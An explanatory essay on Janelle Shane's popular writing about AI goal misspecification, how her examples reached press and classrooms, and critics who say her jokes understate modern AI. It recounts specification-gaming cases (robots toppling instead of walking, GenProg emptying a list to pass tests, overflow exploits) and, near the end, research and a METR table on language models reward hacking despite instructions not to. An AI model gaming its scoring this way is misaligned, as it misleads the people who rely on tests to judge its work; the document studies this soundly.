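# Janelle Shane's influence on public understanding of AI goal misspecification, and its critics

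## What did Janelle Shane show about AI systems that get their goals wrong?

Janelle Shane is an optics research scientist who writes for a general audience about the odd mistakes artificial intelligence (AI) makes. She holds a PhD in electrical engineering. *Engineering alumna trains neural networks to be creative to hilarious results* (UC San Diego, 2017) describes lasers as her day job and neural networks as her hobby. A neural network is a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Shane has written about neural networks on her blog, AI Weirdness, since 2016. Northeastern University (2023) dates one of the blog's machine-written recipes, which calls for 42 cups of milk, to that year. In 2019 she gave a TED talk and published a book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, whose title is a pickup line that one of her networks generated.

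Much of Shane's writing is about what researchers call misspecified objectives, which are goals given to an AI system that differ from what its designer wanted.

### How a goal goes wrong

Because a computer cannot measure what a designer wants, the designer has to give it a proxy, a score it can calculate that stands in for the real aim. For a robot meant to walk well, the proxy might be the distance it covers before it falls. Most of Shane's robot stories involve evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best-scoring designs, make small random changes to the copies, score the results and repeat the process over many generations. The algorithm selects designs only by their score, so if a body that nobody had in mind scores higher than every walking body, the algorithm keeps it.

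Let $U(x)$ be how much the designer would like design $x$, and let $P(x)$ be its score on the proxy. The search looks for the $x$ with the highest $P(x)$. Among ordinary designs, $U$ and $P$ probably rise together, which is why the designer picked $P$. But at the very highest values of $P$, where the designer has usually never seen an example, the two can be completely unrelated.

In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behaviour that meets the literal goal but misses the intended outcome. Other researchers call this reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the description of the task rather than the learning algorithm. They also point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one misses, so specifying the task correctly can matter more as algorithms improve.

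### The jumping robots and their relatives

Shane's clearest example is in *When algorithms surprise us*, an April 2018 post on AI Weirdness. In her telling, a programmer wanted simulated robots that could jump, and first defined jumping height as the height of the robot's tallest block. The search produced very tall robots. The programmer then switched to the height of the block that had started out lowest, and the search produced a robot that could kick a long, skinny leg into the air, which Shane compares to a can-can.

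Each score had a flaw that is easy to see in hindsight. The original measured how high a body reached rather than how far it rose, so a body could score well by starting high. The replacement fixed this by measuring the lowest block, which always starts near the floor, but it no longer required the rest of the body to leave the ground.

Shane retold this experiment and the other robot experiments in the post, with credit, from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. The jumping robots were Peter Krcah's, and the first-hand account differs from hers in a couple of details. Krcah first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached, which is a fairly sensible way to measure a jump. This often worked, producing creatures about 15 cm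 tall that jumped about 7 cm, and only occasionally a motionless tower. Under the second score, some creatures improved nearly tenfold. They had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, and they kicked off and toppled head first so that the foot swung up behind them. The lesson still holds, but Shane's version makes the programmer look more careless than Krcah was and leaves out that the flawed score also produced real jumpers.

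The example of the robot that falls over instead of walking comes from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of blocks in the 1990s. Sims scored each creature on its average speed during ten simulated seconds. Some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and a few of these added a somersault for extra distance. Sims prevented this by giving every creature time to settle before scoring began.

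Shane's account of the deleted list also differs a little from the original. She describes an algorithm that was supposed to sort numbers and "learned to delete the list". The program, GenProg, actually repairs other programs, and its score is the number of tests the repaired code passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the sorting program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order.

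One of Shane's examples comes from 1997, when Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that controls the braking cable on an aircraft carrier. Landings scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Some candidate programs applied a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's storage and rolled over to zero. They received a perfect score, although Shane points out that such a landing would kill the pilot.

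Lehman and colleagues class the landing as a software bug that evolution happened to expose, not as a misspecified goal. They class six of the ten stories in Shane's post that match theirs the same way. Krakovna and colleagues would still count the landing as a misspecified goal. In their view, a designer who trusts a faulty simulator has built a false assumption into the task, and a real traffic-routing system could rest on an equally false assumption that its software has no flaws. Their approach seems better for the landing, because Feldt's aim of low stress was sensible, but the search received the wrong number and the candidates scored very well on it.

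These stories had circulated among researchers for years before anyone collected them. Shane told the magazine Penumbric, in the interview *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, that her interest began with a lecture on such algorithms at Michigan State University in 2002. In one story from the lecture, a search for the most stable arrangement of atoms in a molecule put all the atoms at a single point. Lehman and colleagues print nearly the same story and attribute it to William Punch, of the same university. They had also connected these stories to AI safety themselves, as further concrete examples of reasonable-looking scores that produce perverse results.

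### "Exactly what we ask it to do"

In her TED talk, listed on the subtitling site Amara as *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, Shane uses the anecdotes to argue that AI is dangerous because "it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do", so the hard part of working with it is setting up the problem. She contrasts this with films, where AI stops obeying people and adopts its own goals, which she says existing AI is nowhere near clever enough to do. Her main example is the falling tower, but she replaces Sims's speed score with a looser goal of getting some robot parts from Point A to Point B. She also describes a later experiment by the researcher David Ha, who had to strictly limit the size of a simulated robot's legs because otherwise the program could get through an obstacle course without doing anything one would call walking.

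She then moves to systems in use, though her argument fits some better than others. It fits the recommendation systems at Facebook and YouTube well. Their stated target is clicks and views, and Shane says that recommending conspiracy theories and bigotry is one way to raise both. It also fits Amazon's abandoned résumé sorter. Amazon wanted to hire well, but it trained the program on the résumés of people it had hired before, which gave the program the goal of copying past hiring. The program marked down résumés that mentioned women's colleges or contained the word "women".

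Her remaining case is a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. A driver was using the system on city streets when a truck crossed in front and the car did not brake. Shane tentatively suggests that the system had learned to recognise trucks from behind, as they appear on highways, and mistook the side of this one for a road sign. If so, the system failed at a task its designers had set correctly, under conditions they had not trained it for.

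The same mixture runs through the five principles of AI weirdness in her book:

1. The danger of AI is that it is not smart enough, rather than too smart.
2. AI has roughly the brainpower of a worm.
3. AI does not really understand the problem its users want it to solve.
4. AI will do exactly what people tell it to do, or at least try.
5. AI will take the path of least resistance.

The first three principles are about what AI cannot do, and the last two are about what happens when a program pursues a score. Shane presents all five together, but the last two do not depend on the first three. A far more capable search would still return Sims's toppling tower, because the tower better met the goal he had set. So the fourth and fifth principles can hold even if the comparison of AI to a worm is outdated.

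Shane ends the 2018 post with a joke that makes a serious argument based on the path of least resistance. Killing all humans is very hard, she writes, so if baking a delicious cake also solves the problem and is easier, the program will bake the cake. This is reassuring only while the harmful solution is harder to find, and Krakovna and colleagues' remark about stronger algorithms gives a reason to doubt that it always will be.

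### Three failures that look alike

Shane's blog and talk present the falling tower alongside a network that labels empty fields as containing sheep and another that generates disgusting ice cream flavors. All three examples are funny, and in each a machine produced something nobody wanted. But the failures differ, most obviously in what would fix them.

The tower is an example of specification gaming. It scored very well, and more computing power or a better search would only have produced it sooner, so Sims had to change how he measured success.

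The sheep are a case of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data rather than on the object it is supposed to identify. Shane made the observation herself in a post that Nautilus reprinted as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). Microsoft's Azure image-labelling service put "sheep" on photographs of green hillsides with no sheep in them. Real sheep in unusual settings or colours were mislabelled, as cats when indoors, as dogs when held in someone's arms, and as flowers when painted orange. Shane concluded that the network was using "sheep" as a label for "a sort of treeless grassiness". She inferred this from outputs, without access to the training photographs, and she used a second program, NeuralTalk2, for most of the Twitter thread where she gathered such mistakes. Still, errors in both directions are decent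 evidence that these programs relied on the background.

The sheep network's objective matched what its trainers wanted. They wanted the label "sheep" on pictures of sheep, and they scored the network on matching labels that people had supplied by hand. Labelling an empty field "sheep" is a mistake by that standard, so the remedy is to keep the goal and add more varied photographs, with sheep off the grass and grass without sheep. Krakovna and colleagues define specification more broadly, to include the choice of training environment. By extension, a photo collection in which sheep nearly always stand on grass would be a badly specified task. That is a defensible use of the word, but it groups a system that scores very well on its stated goal with one that gets the stated goal wrong. The same applies to an example in the TED talk that Shane took from other researchers, a network that identified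 a trophy fish called the tench partly by the human fingers holding it.

The ice cream and paint names came from a small model that imitated its examples poorly. Shane generated both with a character-level neural network, which learns to predict the next letter and builds new names one letter at a time. She reported in AI Weirdness (2018) that a network trained on 1,600 real ice cream flavours, collected by a middle-school coding class, produced Bloodie Chunk, Candied Nose and Gu Creamie Turd, along with plausible flavours such as Cherry Chai and Lime Cardamom. Neither "nose" nor "turd" appeared in the list. The network had assembled them from letter patterns it had only partly learned.

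The paint experiment, from May 2017, is more informative because Shane tried to improve it. In *New paint colors invented by neural network*, she gave the program about 7,700 Sherwin-Williams colours, each with its name and the three numbers that define its shade. She later noted on AI Weirdness that the program had no earlier training on English. It invented names such as Stanky Bean and Turdly. It learned to write valid colour numbers first, then to spell "green" and "gray", but it never reliably matched words to shades.

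Within days she got better results, which she described in a follow-up on AI Weirdness. She lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how often the program picks a less likely next letter over the most likely one. The names then matched the colours better, with no retraining. Changing the numerical system for describing colours made little difference. A larger list, which a reader had compiled from several paint companies and a public survey, helped most, with every name in lower case. Nearly every name the program produced now suited its colour. The task was still to predict the next character. As the program got better at that task, Shane got more of what she wanted, whereas some of Krcah's highest-scoring creatures did not jump.

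In her TED talk, Shane nevertheless counts the paint names as a misspecified objective. She thought she was asking for attractive names, but she had actually asked the program to imitate the letter combinations in the list, and had told it nothing about what words mean or which ones to avoid. She is right that there was a gap. The training score doesn't distinguish a wrong letter that produces harmless nonsense from one that produces an obscenity, and a paint company would care a great deal about the difference. But the gap explains only a small part of the result, because real paint names are nearly all pleasant and a program that imitated them well would seldom write Turdly.

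Her argument is stronger for the larger text generators that came later. In the Penumbric interview she described programs that write fluent paragraphs containing falsehoods, because training rewarded them for predicting the next character and not for being correct about the world. Training barely penalizes such a program for getting one digit of a date wrong. Better imitation alone does not fix this, since a false sentence can be a good imitation of the text people write.

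## How did her examples reach the press, classrooms and AI safety outreach?

Shane's jokes spread well before her argument about goals did. According to UC San Diego, her work first got attention through the paint colours of May 2017. An American Mathematical Society blog listed mentions in Ars Technica, The AV Club and The Atlantic, and linked to Shane's blog for the full story. In *The Robots Are Color-Blind, and Other News*, Piepenbring (2017) jokingly presented the experiment in The Paris Review as proof that robots despise people for finding beauty in colour. The joke relies on the film version of AI, a machine with its own opinions, which Shane later argued against.

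Smithsonian Magazine covered the pickup lines she generated that year in more depth. It explained how a neural network differs from a conventional computer, and quoted Shane on why hers never produced the worst lines, most of which relied on wordplay it could not reproduce. Her explanation concerns what a small network can learn, not the goals it is given.

Shane was already telling stories about misspecified goals. In Recursor.tv's *Janelle Shane and the Art of Neural Network Science*, an interview from around 2017, she described a search that put every atom of a molecule at the same point. But her paint colours and pickup lines spread instead, and most readers saw them without the molecule story.

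CNN's *This quirky experiment highlights AI's biggest challenges* (2018) presented one of Shane's examples as a warning about biased data, with mortgages and jobs as the serious cases. She had trained a network on Halloween costumes, and it kept suggesting things like "sexy lamp" because "sexy" appeared so often in her lists. She told CNN that the network was answering the question "What did the humans in my data set do?" rather than looking for the best answer. She later explained Amazon's résumé sorter in much the same way. CNN's use of the example is fair, but a reader would probably conclude that the remedy is always cleaner data rather than a better goal.

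### The book and its reviews

Coverage changed when the book came out in November 2019, because journalists could now use Shane's robot examples as well as her paint colours. Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, an interview from that month, is the fullest press account of misspecified goals. In it, Shane described a program that designed a lens system that worked very well but included a lens 50 feet thick. She also told the stories of the falling tower, the deleted list and a tic-tac-toe program from the 1990s.

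The tic-tac-toe program played remotely against other programmers' entries on an infinitely large board. It answered any opening move with a square an enormous distance away. The opponent then tried to represent a board large enough to contain that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Shane then made the same point about YouTube's recommendations, as she had in her TED talk.

She also told Gizmodo that the book relies on such old stories because she looked for behaviour that had stayed the same since the field's early days. She had started writing in 2017, which by 2019 was already "ages ago in the world of AI". She included the tower because it had appeared in the 1990s and again in recent experiments.

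Ira Flatow interviewed Shane on the radio programme Science Friday on 8 November 2019, in *For Better Or Weirder*. He opened by saying that AI can only do exactly what people tell it to, but the main example that followed fit this point poorly. An Uber self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and Flatow explained that nobody had told its software that pedestrians could be outside crosswalks. Shane treated this as a case of software following a bad instruction. It seems closer to the Tesla crash in her TED talk, where the designers had the right aim but wrong assumptions about the road. Flatow then compared the problem to the old programming rule "garbage in, garbage out", and Shane agreed that the rule still holds. It applies to biased hiring data, but it does not explain Karl Sims's toppling creatures, which had no bad data to learn from and fell over because doing so satisfied their scoring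 rule.

The segment also had jokes. Shane had given a couple of hundred past Science Friday topics to a large text generator from OpenAI, which produced "pigeon foes" and "horse cobra" as topics for future shows.

The reviewer for Physics World (2020), one of two reviews from that year, separated Shane's claims more clearly than she does. The reviewer repeated that AI is about as bright as an earthworm, but wrote that its most serious problem is its tendency to behave in ways its creators never intended. The examples include the falling tower, the biased hiring program and robots that exploit flaws in a simulation to teleport. The reviewer also quoted Shane's comparison of the walking programs to "very literal-minded toddlers".

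The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go*, from April 2020, adds another example from the book. An algorithm was supposed to write programs that performed basic computing tasks using as little power as possible, and it wrote programs that were permanently asleep. The reviewer slightly misreported Shane's account of the Tesla crash, writing that Autopilot could only recognise trucks coming from behind the car, whereas Shane had suggested that it recognised trucks by their rear ends.

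All four outlets passed on both Shane's point about goals and her view that AI was weak, and a reader could easily take AI's weakness as a reason not to worry about its goals. The Monitor's reviewer called the book "comforting" because it made a convincing case that AI would not take people's jobs in the near future. On Science Friday, Shane said that AI smarter than people would probably not arrive in our lifetimes, but neither this prediction nor the one about jobs follows from her example of the falling tower.

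Journalists have kept interviewing Shane since chatbots became common, but their questions have changed. A later Scientific American interview included discussion of a spotless giraffe that stumps AI and whether anyone can fully trust a chatbot's accuracy.

### In the classroom

The middle-school coders in Shane's TED talk were students in Ms. Johnson's coding classes at Kealing Middle School in Austin, Texas. In May 2018 they used a neural network to invent ice cream flavours, which Shane described on AI Weirdness as "much better than mine". The students had collected a much larger list of flavours than she had, and she had accidentally mixed hers with the names of metal bands. They then gave her their 1,600 flavours to see what she could do with them.

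The talk shortens this to a joint project in which Shane and the coders fed the list to an algorithm together. In *10 things artificial intelligence did in 2018*, on AI Weirdness, she had kept the students' results separate from her own. Coverage of the flavours also varied in whether it credited the students. *Ask An Ice Cream Professional*, a post on the blog Kottke.org, credited the class. Six months later, a CNN article opened with praline cheddar swirl, apple pistachio mouth and roasted monster dream, all of which Shane had generated from the students' list, but it did not mention the students.

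The Kealing project mostly taught students about data. They could see that a longer, cleaner list gave better flavours than a short one full of metal bands. It taught them less about goals, because their network had the same task as Shane's and did it better.

A contest at the 2019 TED conference in Vancouver would make a better lesson about goals. AI Weirdness (2019) describes a workshop run by Simone Giertz, an inventor known for deliberately terrible robots. Each team had about an hour to build something that could cross one metre of carpet to a finish line. The teams had four weak motors that could each twitch only 90 degrees, a heavy control board and battery pack, and a counter full of pipe cleaners, foam blocks and popsicle sticks.

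Shane asked herself what an AI would do, and her team built a tower that would fall over the finish line. Giertz came by their table once the plan became obvious. The rules did not say that every part of the robot had to cross, but a falling tower was plainly not what she had in mind. She eventually let it compete and put off deciding whether it was legal. The tower fell within the first half-second and missed the line by an inch. The winner waddled across on four foam flippers, and half the robots never crossed the starting line.

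The exercise is good because it puts people on both sides of the problem, with the builders looking for the easiest way to satisfy a rule and the organiser discovering what the rule left out. Unlike Sims, Giertz could watch the loophole being built and talk to the builders. The exercise would make the point better with a slightly taller tower. The workshop was for conference-goers, but the parts are cheap and a teacher could easily run it.

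The best-documented use of Shane's work in formal teaching is at Wellesley College in Massachusetts, where her book was the main textbook for CS 232, an undergraduate AI course, in fall 2023. Carolyn Anderson, who teaches the course, used it again in spring 2024, when her *CS 232* syllabus paired it with *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard technical textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the slides for her first lecture, Anderson (2024) told students that most readings would come from Shane's book. The course required two earlier computer science courses, so the students were not beginners, and about three-quarters of each assignment was Python programming.

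Anderson had dropped Shane's book by fall 2026. The main book in her *CS 232* syllabus (2026) is Verity Harding's *AI Needs You*, and Shane's name does not appear. Anderson gives no reason. Age alone probably doesn't explain the change, because she kept the third edition of Russell and Norvig, which is about a decade older than Shane's book.

Teaching lists also recommend the TED talk, but they often leave out its point about goals. We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, lists the talk as a beginner's resource on AI methods. Its summary closely follows TED's description, keeping the "weird, sometimes alarming antics" and the claim that AI doesn't measure up to real brains, but it omits the opening sentence about AI doing exactly what we ask. Net Literacy's *Best of TedX* recommends the talk mainly for its ice cream flavours, which it contrasts with killer robots.

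In a 2021 article, Cambridge Language Sciences used Shane's chat-up lines to explain how language models work, rather than to illustrate goal misspecification. The article attributes the lines to networks based on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. But one of them, "You look like a thing and I love you", predates GPT-3, since it was the title of her 2019 book.

In October 2025 a teacher wrote about the talk in *The danger of AI is weirder than you think by Janelle Shane*, a post on EdTech Inspired. The teacher sensibly concludes that we should treat AI output with suspicion and show students how to test it and compare sources. But the post is an unreliable guide to what Shane said. It describes examples about colourising historical photographs and auto-completing recipes, neither of which is in the talk, and quotes her as saying that AI is "most dangerous when it seems almost right",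 which is not in the transcript. It also leaves out the falling tower, which takes up much of the talk's first half. The teacher took away a lesson about trusting AI but none about its goals, though one post can't show what audiences in general remember.

No published study appears to measure what people learn from Shane's examples, or from funny stories about misspecified goals in general. Researchers have studied other AI lessons. *Learning to Think like a Neuron in Middle School*, for example, reports on 21 seventh graders who used a browser tool to adjust a simple artificial neuron until it made the right decisions. The researchers collected surveys, video and worksheets, and found a way of guiding the students that led them to master the problems. Researchers could test Shane's material similarly by giving students a new scoring rule and asking, before and after they watch the talk,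 how a robot might cheat it.

### AI safety outreach and the problem of credit

The evidence is weakest for AI safety outreach. There is no well-documented case of a safety course, forum or explainer using Shane's work, although safety educators use many of the same stories.

Many of these examples spread through Victoria Krakovna, lead author of DeepMind's article on specification gaming. She published a list of examples on her blog on 2 April 2018, the same month Shane wrote about the jumping robots. That November, Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* retold the story of tall creatures that gained speed by falling over, and credited Krakovna's list.

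A regular Boing Boing reader could have enjoyed Shane's work for years but learned about specification gaming, in which machines exploit loopholes in their goals, from Krakovna. In December 2018, Boing Boing (2018) published Shane's machine-written cookie names with her short explanation of how the network imitates text. When it covered specification gaming, it directed readers to Krakovna, with examples such as a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block across a table but moved the table instead.

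Krakovna's list also has a record of use in the AI safety community, which Shane's work lacks. A copy, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, is on LessWrong, a forum with much AI safety discussion. Posts there still linked to it in February and July 2026, including one on how hard alignment is and another on an experiment in which language models administered electric shocks.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a 2021 guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the tic-tac-toe program, robots that exploit simulator bugs, the recommendation systems at Facebook and YouTube, and Amazon's résumé sorter, all of which Shane used in her talk or interviews (Rudner and Toner, 2021). But for the game and the robots, it cites Lehman and colleagues' collection, OpenAI's research and Krakovna's list. The overlap would be expected if everyone were drawing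 on the same few sources, so it isn't good evidence that Shane influenced the guide.

They also go further than Shane by distinguishing what a designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). They tell policymakers to worry more about slow failures that appear only after a system is in wide use than about robots that exploit simulators, which engineers usually notice before release.

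Citations, links, Shane's drawings and names that only her networks produced, such as Stanky Bean, are evidence of her influence, but a familiar anecdote is not. Her wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Hackaday's writer described AI as doing "exactly what it's told, rather than exactly what you intended" five months before her TED talk. Rudner and Toner credit Stuart Russell with a similar idea from 2014, in which King Midas and the genie's owner get precisely what they wished for.

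Simplifications may be better evidence of her influence, because two people are less likely to make the same one independently. One of Shane's simplifications is a sorting algorithm that deletes its list. In the GenProg story that Boing Boing took from Krakovna's list, the program deletes the file of correct answers. A lecture that uses the deleted-list example therefore probably owes something to Shane, even if the lecturer doesn't know it.

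Shane may have influenced safety educators who don't cite her. Net Literacy reported that her talk had over 1.3 million views, and some of those viewers may well teach or write about AI safety. A careful writer who first heard about the falling tower from Shane would look up the experiment and cite Sims instead.

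## Do jokes about small, old models understate what AI can do?

Shane made many of her early lists with character-level neural networks that ran on her laptop and had never seen English before she gave them a list. When such a network names a paint colour Turdly, the mistake shows the limits of a tiny program with very little to learn from, but it is almost no evidence of what a large language model trained on much of the internet can do. The joke usually reaches people as one about AI, though, and someone who has laughed at dozens of these lists may decide that AI in general is hopeless and be slow to notice when that stops being true.

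At least one review, Kara.Reviews' *Review of You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, gives the book's main takeaway as "AIs are not smart. Not at all." The reviewer adds that the funny outputs make this point better than a dry technical explanation could.

Terence Eden, in *Book Review*, called Shane's book "somewhat dated" because it came out just before large language models took off. Eden also complained that its many lists of daft outputs wear thin and feel like padding, but still rated the book "Good" and thought its fundamentals were sound.

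The lists may also teach people to look for the wrong kind of mistake. *The Post-‘Weirdness’ Era of Machine-Generated Jokes* (Evalyn, 2023) puts Shane's old recipes and candy-heart messages next to new candy hearts from ChatGPT. Evalyn's slides describe commercial AIs as "confident bullshitters, not bumbling failures". The slides are about comedy and don't criticise Shane, but a reader who has learned to recognise AI mistakes by their silliness will probably miss the fluent ones.

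Two other arguments are aimed at the whole genre of publishing AI blunders, not at Shane. One, from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, is that a failed prompt can't show that a model lacks some knowledge. A good answer shows that the model has the ability, but a bad one may only mean that the question was confusing or that the program happened to pick an unlikely word. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, critics of language models, looked for GPT-3's failures through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on it. Douglas Summers-Stay then put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, and it solved half of them. This is a good reason to distrust a single funny answer as evidence of what a model can't do, but it is less help to someone who needs a reliable answer and doesn't know which wording will produce one.

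The other argument is that making models larger fixes such errors. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet on this in a June 2022 post called *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. The *Gary Marcus* page in an unofficial index of the blog also lists his follow-up, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. The blog's readers had a smaller version of the argument. One wrote that GPT could not predict what happens if you stir a drink with a cigarette, because nobody had ever written about it. Another replied with the model's answer, in which the ash made the lemonade more bitter and the narrator poured it out.

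The optimists have mostly been right about text. SimpleBench is a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems that its makers designed to favour people over language models. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, but the makers have since crossed out their claim that this score beat every model they had tested.

### The spotless giraffe

Shane replies to this kind of criticism in Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*. She agrees the technology has changed a great deal, but says the kinds of mistakes it makes go "back to the very beginning".

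Her main example is a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in July 2023. The last known case was before the internet, so image-labelling programs had hardly any pictures of spotless giraffes to learn from. She told the magazine that they still described the giraffe as spotted because spots were expected.

Shane describes the experiment behind the story in *AI vs a giraffe with no spots* on AI Weirdness, and calls it "very brief and entirely unscientific". She tried two programs that ranked fairly high on leaderboards at the time. MMICL kept repeating that a giraffe was standing next to a fence, even after she told it that the giraffe had no spots. InstructBLIP described two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella that were not in the picture. When she asked about the giraffe's coat, InstructBLIP once correctly described it as an unusual plain brown, but on later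 tries it gave other answers, including that the giraffe was wearing a coat.

Shane then asked InstructBLIP whether the giraffe was striped, spotted or plain, and it answered "striped". When she listed "spotted" or "plain" first, it answered "spotted". She repeated the questions with a photograph of an ordinary baby giraffe and got the same range of answers, including "striped".

This control is the most useful part of the experiment, and it complicates the version Shane told Scientific American. If the program had been relying on what giraffes usually look like, it would have called both animals spotted. Instead, its answers depended heavily on the order of the words in the question, and the coat in the photograph seems to have made little difference. That fits her remark that such a program is "not really looking at the spots". But a program that calls a normal giraffe striped may just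 be weak, and the experiment can't show whether a stronger one would fail too.

Her reply is right about some kinds of mistakes. The giraffe answers resemble the 2018 sheep labels because both programs gave plausible descriptions without relying on the feature that mattered. Other kinds of mistakes have disappeared. Current models can spell "gray", and Shane told the magazine that she misses the half-garbled text of the early networks. Her reply also doesn't cover how often the mistakes happen, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on AI.

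### How often do easy questions still go wrong?

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They included only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that each failure would be simple to explain, relatable and shocking, much like the failures in a good AI Weirdness post.

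Even on questions chosen this way, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

Much of that drop may be arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four questions in a row right is $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$. The lower figure therefore needn't be a sign of hidden incompetence, but it does show how even infrequent errors add up for someone who uses the model all day or a company that wants to run it unattended.

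These results mostly support Shane's critics. Modern AI fails easy questions far less often than her paint network produced odd names. But the results also give her reply some support, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped far less with that than with text.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap on visual tasks that require searching an image, such as counting tangled loops. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (about 11%), while three people averaged 96%. Newer models may well do better, but for now Shane's giraffe example is a better guide to what is hard for AI than her paint names are.

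### When the answer has to be correct

Shane concludes from such mistakes that generative AI is a poor choice for any task where a correct answer matters, as she told Scientific American. Her reason is the one she gave Penumbric, which she summarized for SmartBrief by saying that "probable" doesn't always mean "accurate". Her most worrying example is AI-generated mushroom-hunting books that contain dangerous advice.

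Mathematics is an awkward case for her advice because a single false step invalidates a proof. Yet Kelly and colleagues open their paper with AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also cite a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments step by step. In this kind of work, a model can produce many bad proofs as long as the checker rejects them.

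Shane had described the same arrangement in her Scientific American interview, where she praised the use of AI in drug discovery to propose promising compounds that people then test in the lab. So her advice is too broad as she states it. Her own example suggests a better version, which is to use generative AI for such tasks only when there is a reliable way to check the result. Someone with an AI-written mushroom guide may have no safe way to check it.

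Even a very good checker is a proxy. Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as someone typed it in, but a person still has to check that this is the theorem mathematicians care about. GenProg's tests had the same limitation, since an empty list could pass them.

### Trying a larger model

One fairly simple way to tell whether a blunder comes from a weak model or from its goal is to keep the objective fixed and switch to a larger or otherwise more capable model. The stronger model should raise the proxy score $P$. If the error disappears and $U$, what the designer wanted, also rises, the error came from weakness. If $P$ rises but the error persists or grows, the objective is the most likely cause.

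Shane has more or less run this test on her paint names. In AI Weirdness' *New AI paint colors* (2022), she compared her original network with GPT-3, which also learned by predicting text but from a far larger collection. From a couple of examples, the largest version of GPT-3, DaVinci, learned to write a name followed by three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The smallest, Ada, often got this format wrong. It gave a colour called Painted Batman a red value of 2179, and another, Starbat, four numbers instead of three.

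The formatting errors and accidental obscenities mostly disappeared in larger models, so they came from the small models' limited ability. When Shane gave the large models a list of ordinary paint names, they produced more ordinary paint names.

But many of those names were real ones that the models had copied from the internet, or altered only slightly. Shane wanted new names, and training a model to predict existing text rewards it for reproducing that text. A larger model can memorise more, so this fault probably gets worse with size, which suggests that the objective is the cause. To get entertaining colours out of GPT-3, she had to prompt it with the garbled names from her old network. Her TED talk presents the paint names as a case of a misspecified objective, and they do show one, but through the copying rather than through odd names like Turdly.

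Ben Myers noticed a similar pattern in image generators after reading Shane's giraffe post. Myers has no thumbs and has hands that bend inwards at the wrists. In *I'm a Spotless Giraffe* (benmyers.dev), Myers describes asking DALL-E and Midjourney for a picture of such hands and getting standard ones, however specific the request. Retraining had made the generators much better at typical bodies. Myers suspects that it also made unusual bodies harder to produce, because the companies wanted to avoid shocking their users. If so, the objective is at fault, and a larger model with the same objective wouldn't help. But Myers didn't measure the change over time, and a lack of similar photographs in the training data could explain much of it.

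The test has limits. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The contest produced 11 such tasks, and the paper attributes some of the failures to flaws in the training objective and data. One cause was that larger models were more likely to repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt, which closely resembles the copied paint names.

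But Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested still larger models on the same 11 tasks and found that performance kept getting worse on only four. On others, it fell and then recovered. They think those tasks contained an easier distractor task that only a sufficiently large model could avoid. Someone who compares only two model sizes could therefore blame the training objective for an error that a larger model would not make.

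An error that grows with model size does not prove that the objective is wrong. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared larger and smaller versions of openly available models that handle both images and text. The larger version did better in about three-quarters of the comparisons but worse on some visual tasks. The versions also differed in design and training data, so the study could not isolate the effect of size.

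### Specification gaming in stronger models

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran a much cleaner version of the test on specification gaming. They built four environments with deliberately flawed proxy scores and varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training time, how finely agents could control their actions and how noisy their observations were. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy score and a lower true score than weaker ones. In some cases, behaviour shifted and the true score dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of capability, so good results from a slightly weaker agent would have given little warning.

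These were not large language models, and the evidence from today's systems is more mixed. Rogero (2026) reviewed that evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Two of its comparisons found that more capable models generally game their tests more often, though each had one model family as an exception. A third found the opposite.

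This evidence is less informative than the 2022 experiment, because companies train their models differently and may fix flawed scores between releases. Still, specification gaming has not disappeared as models have improved, and Rogero finds that the methods are getting more sophisticated.

Telling a model not to do it doesn't help much either. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how often a model exploited its scoring under different instructions. Rogero reprints the results:

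| Instruction added to the task | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
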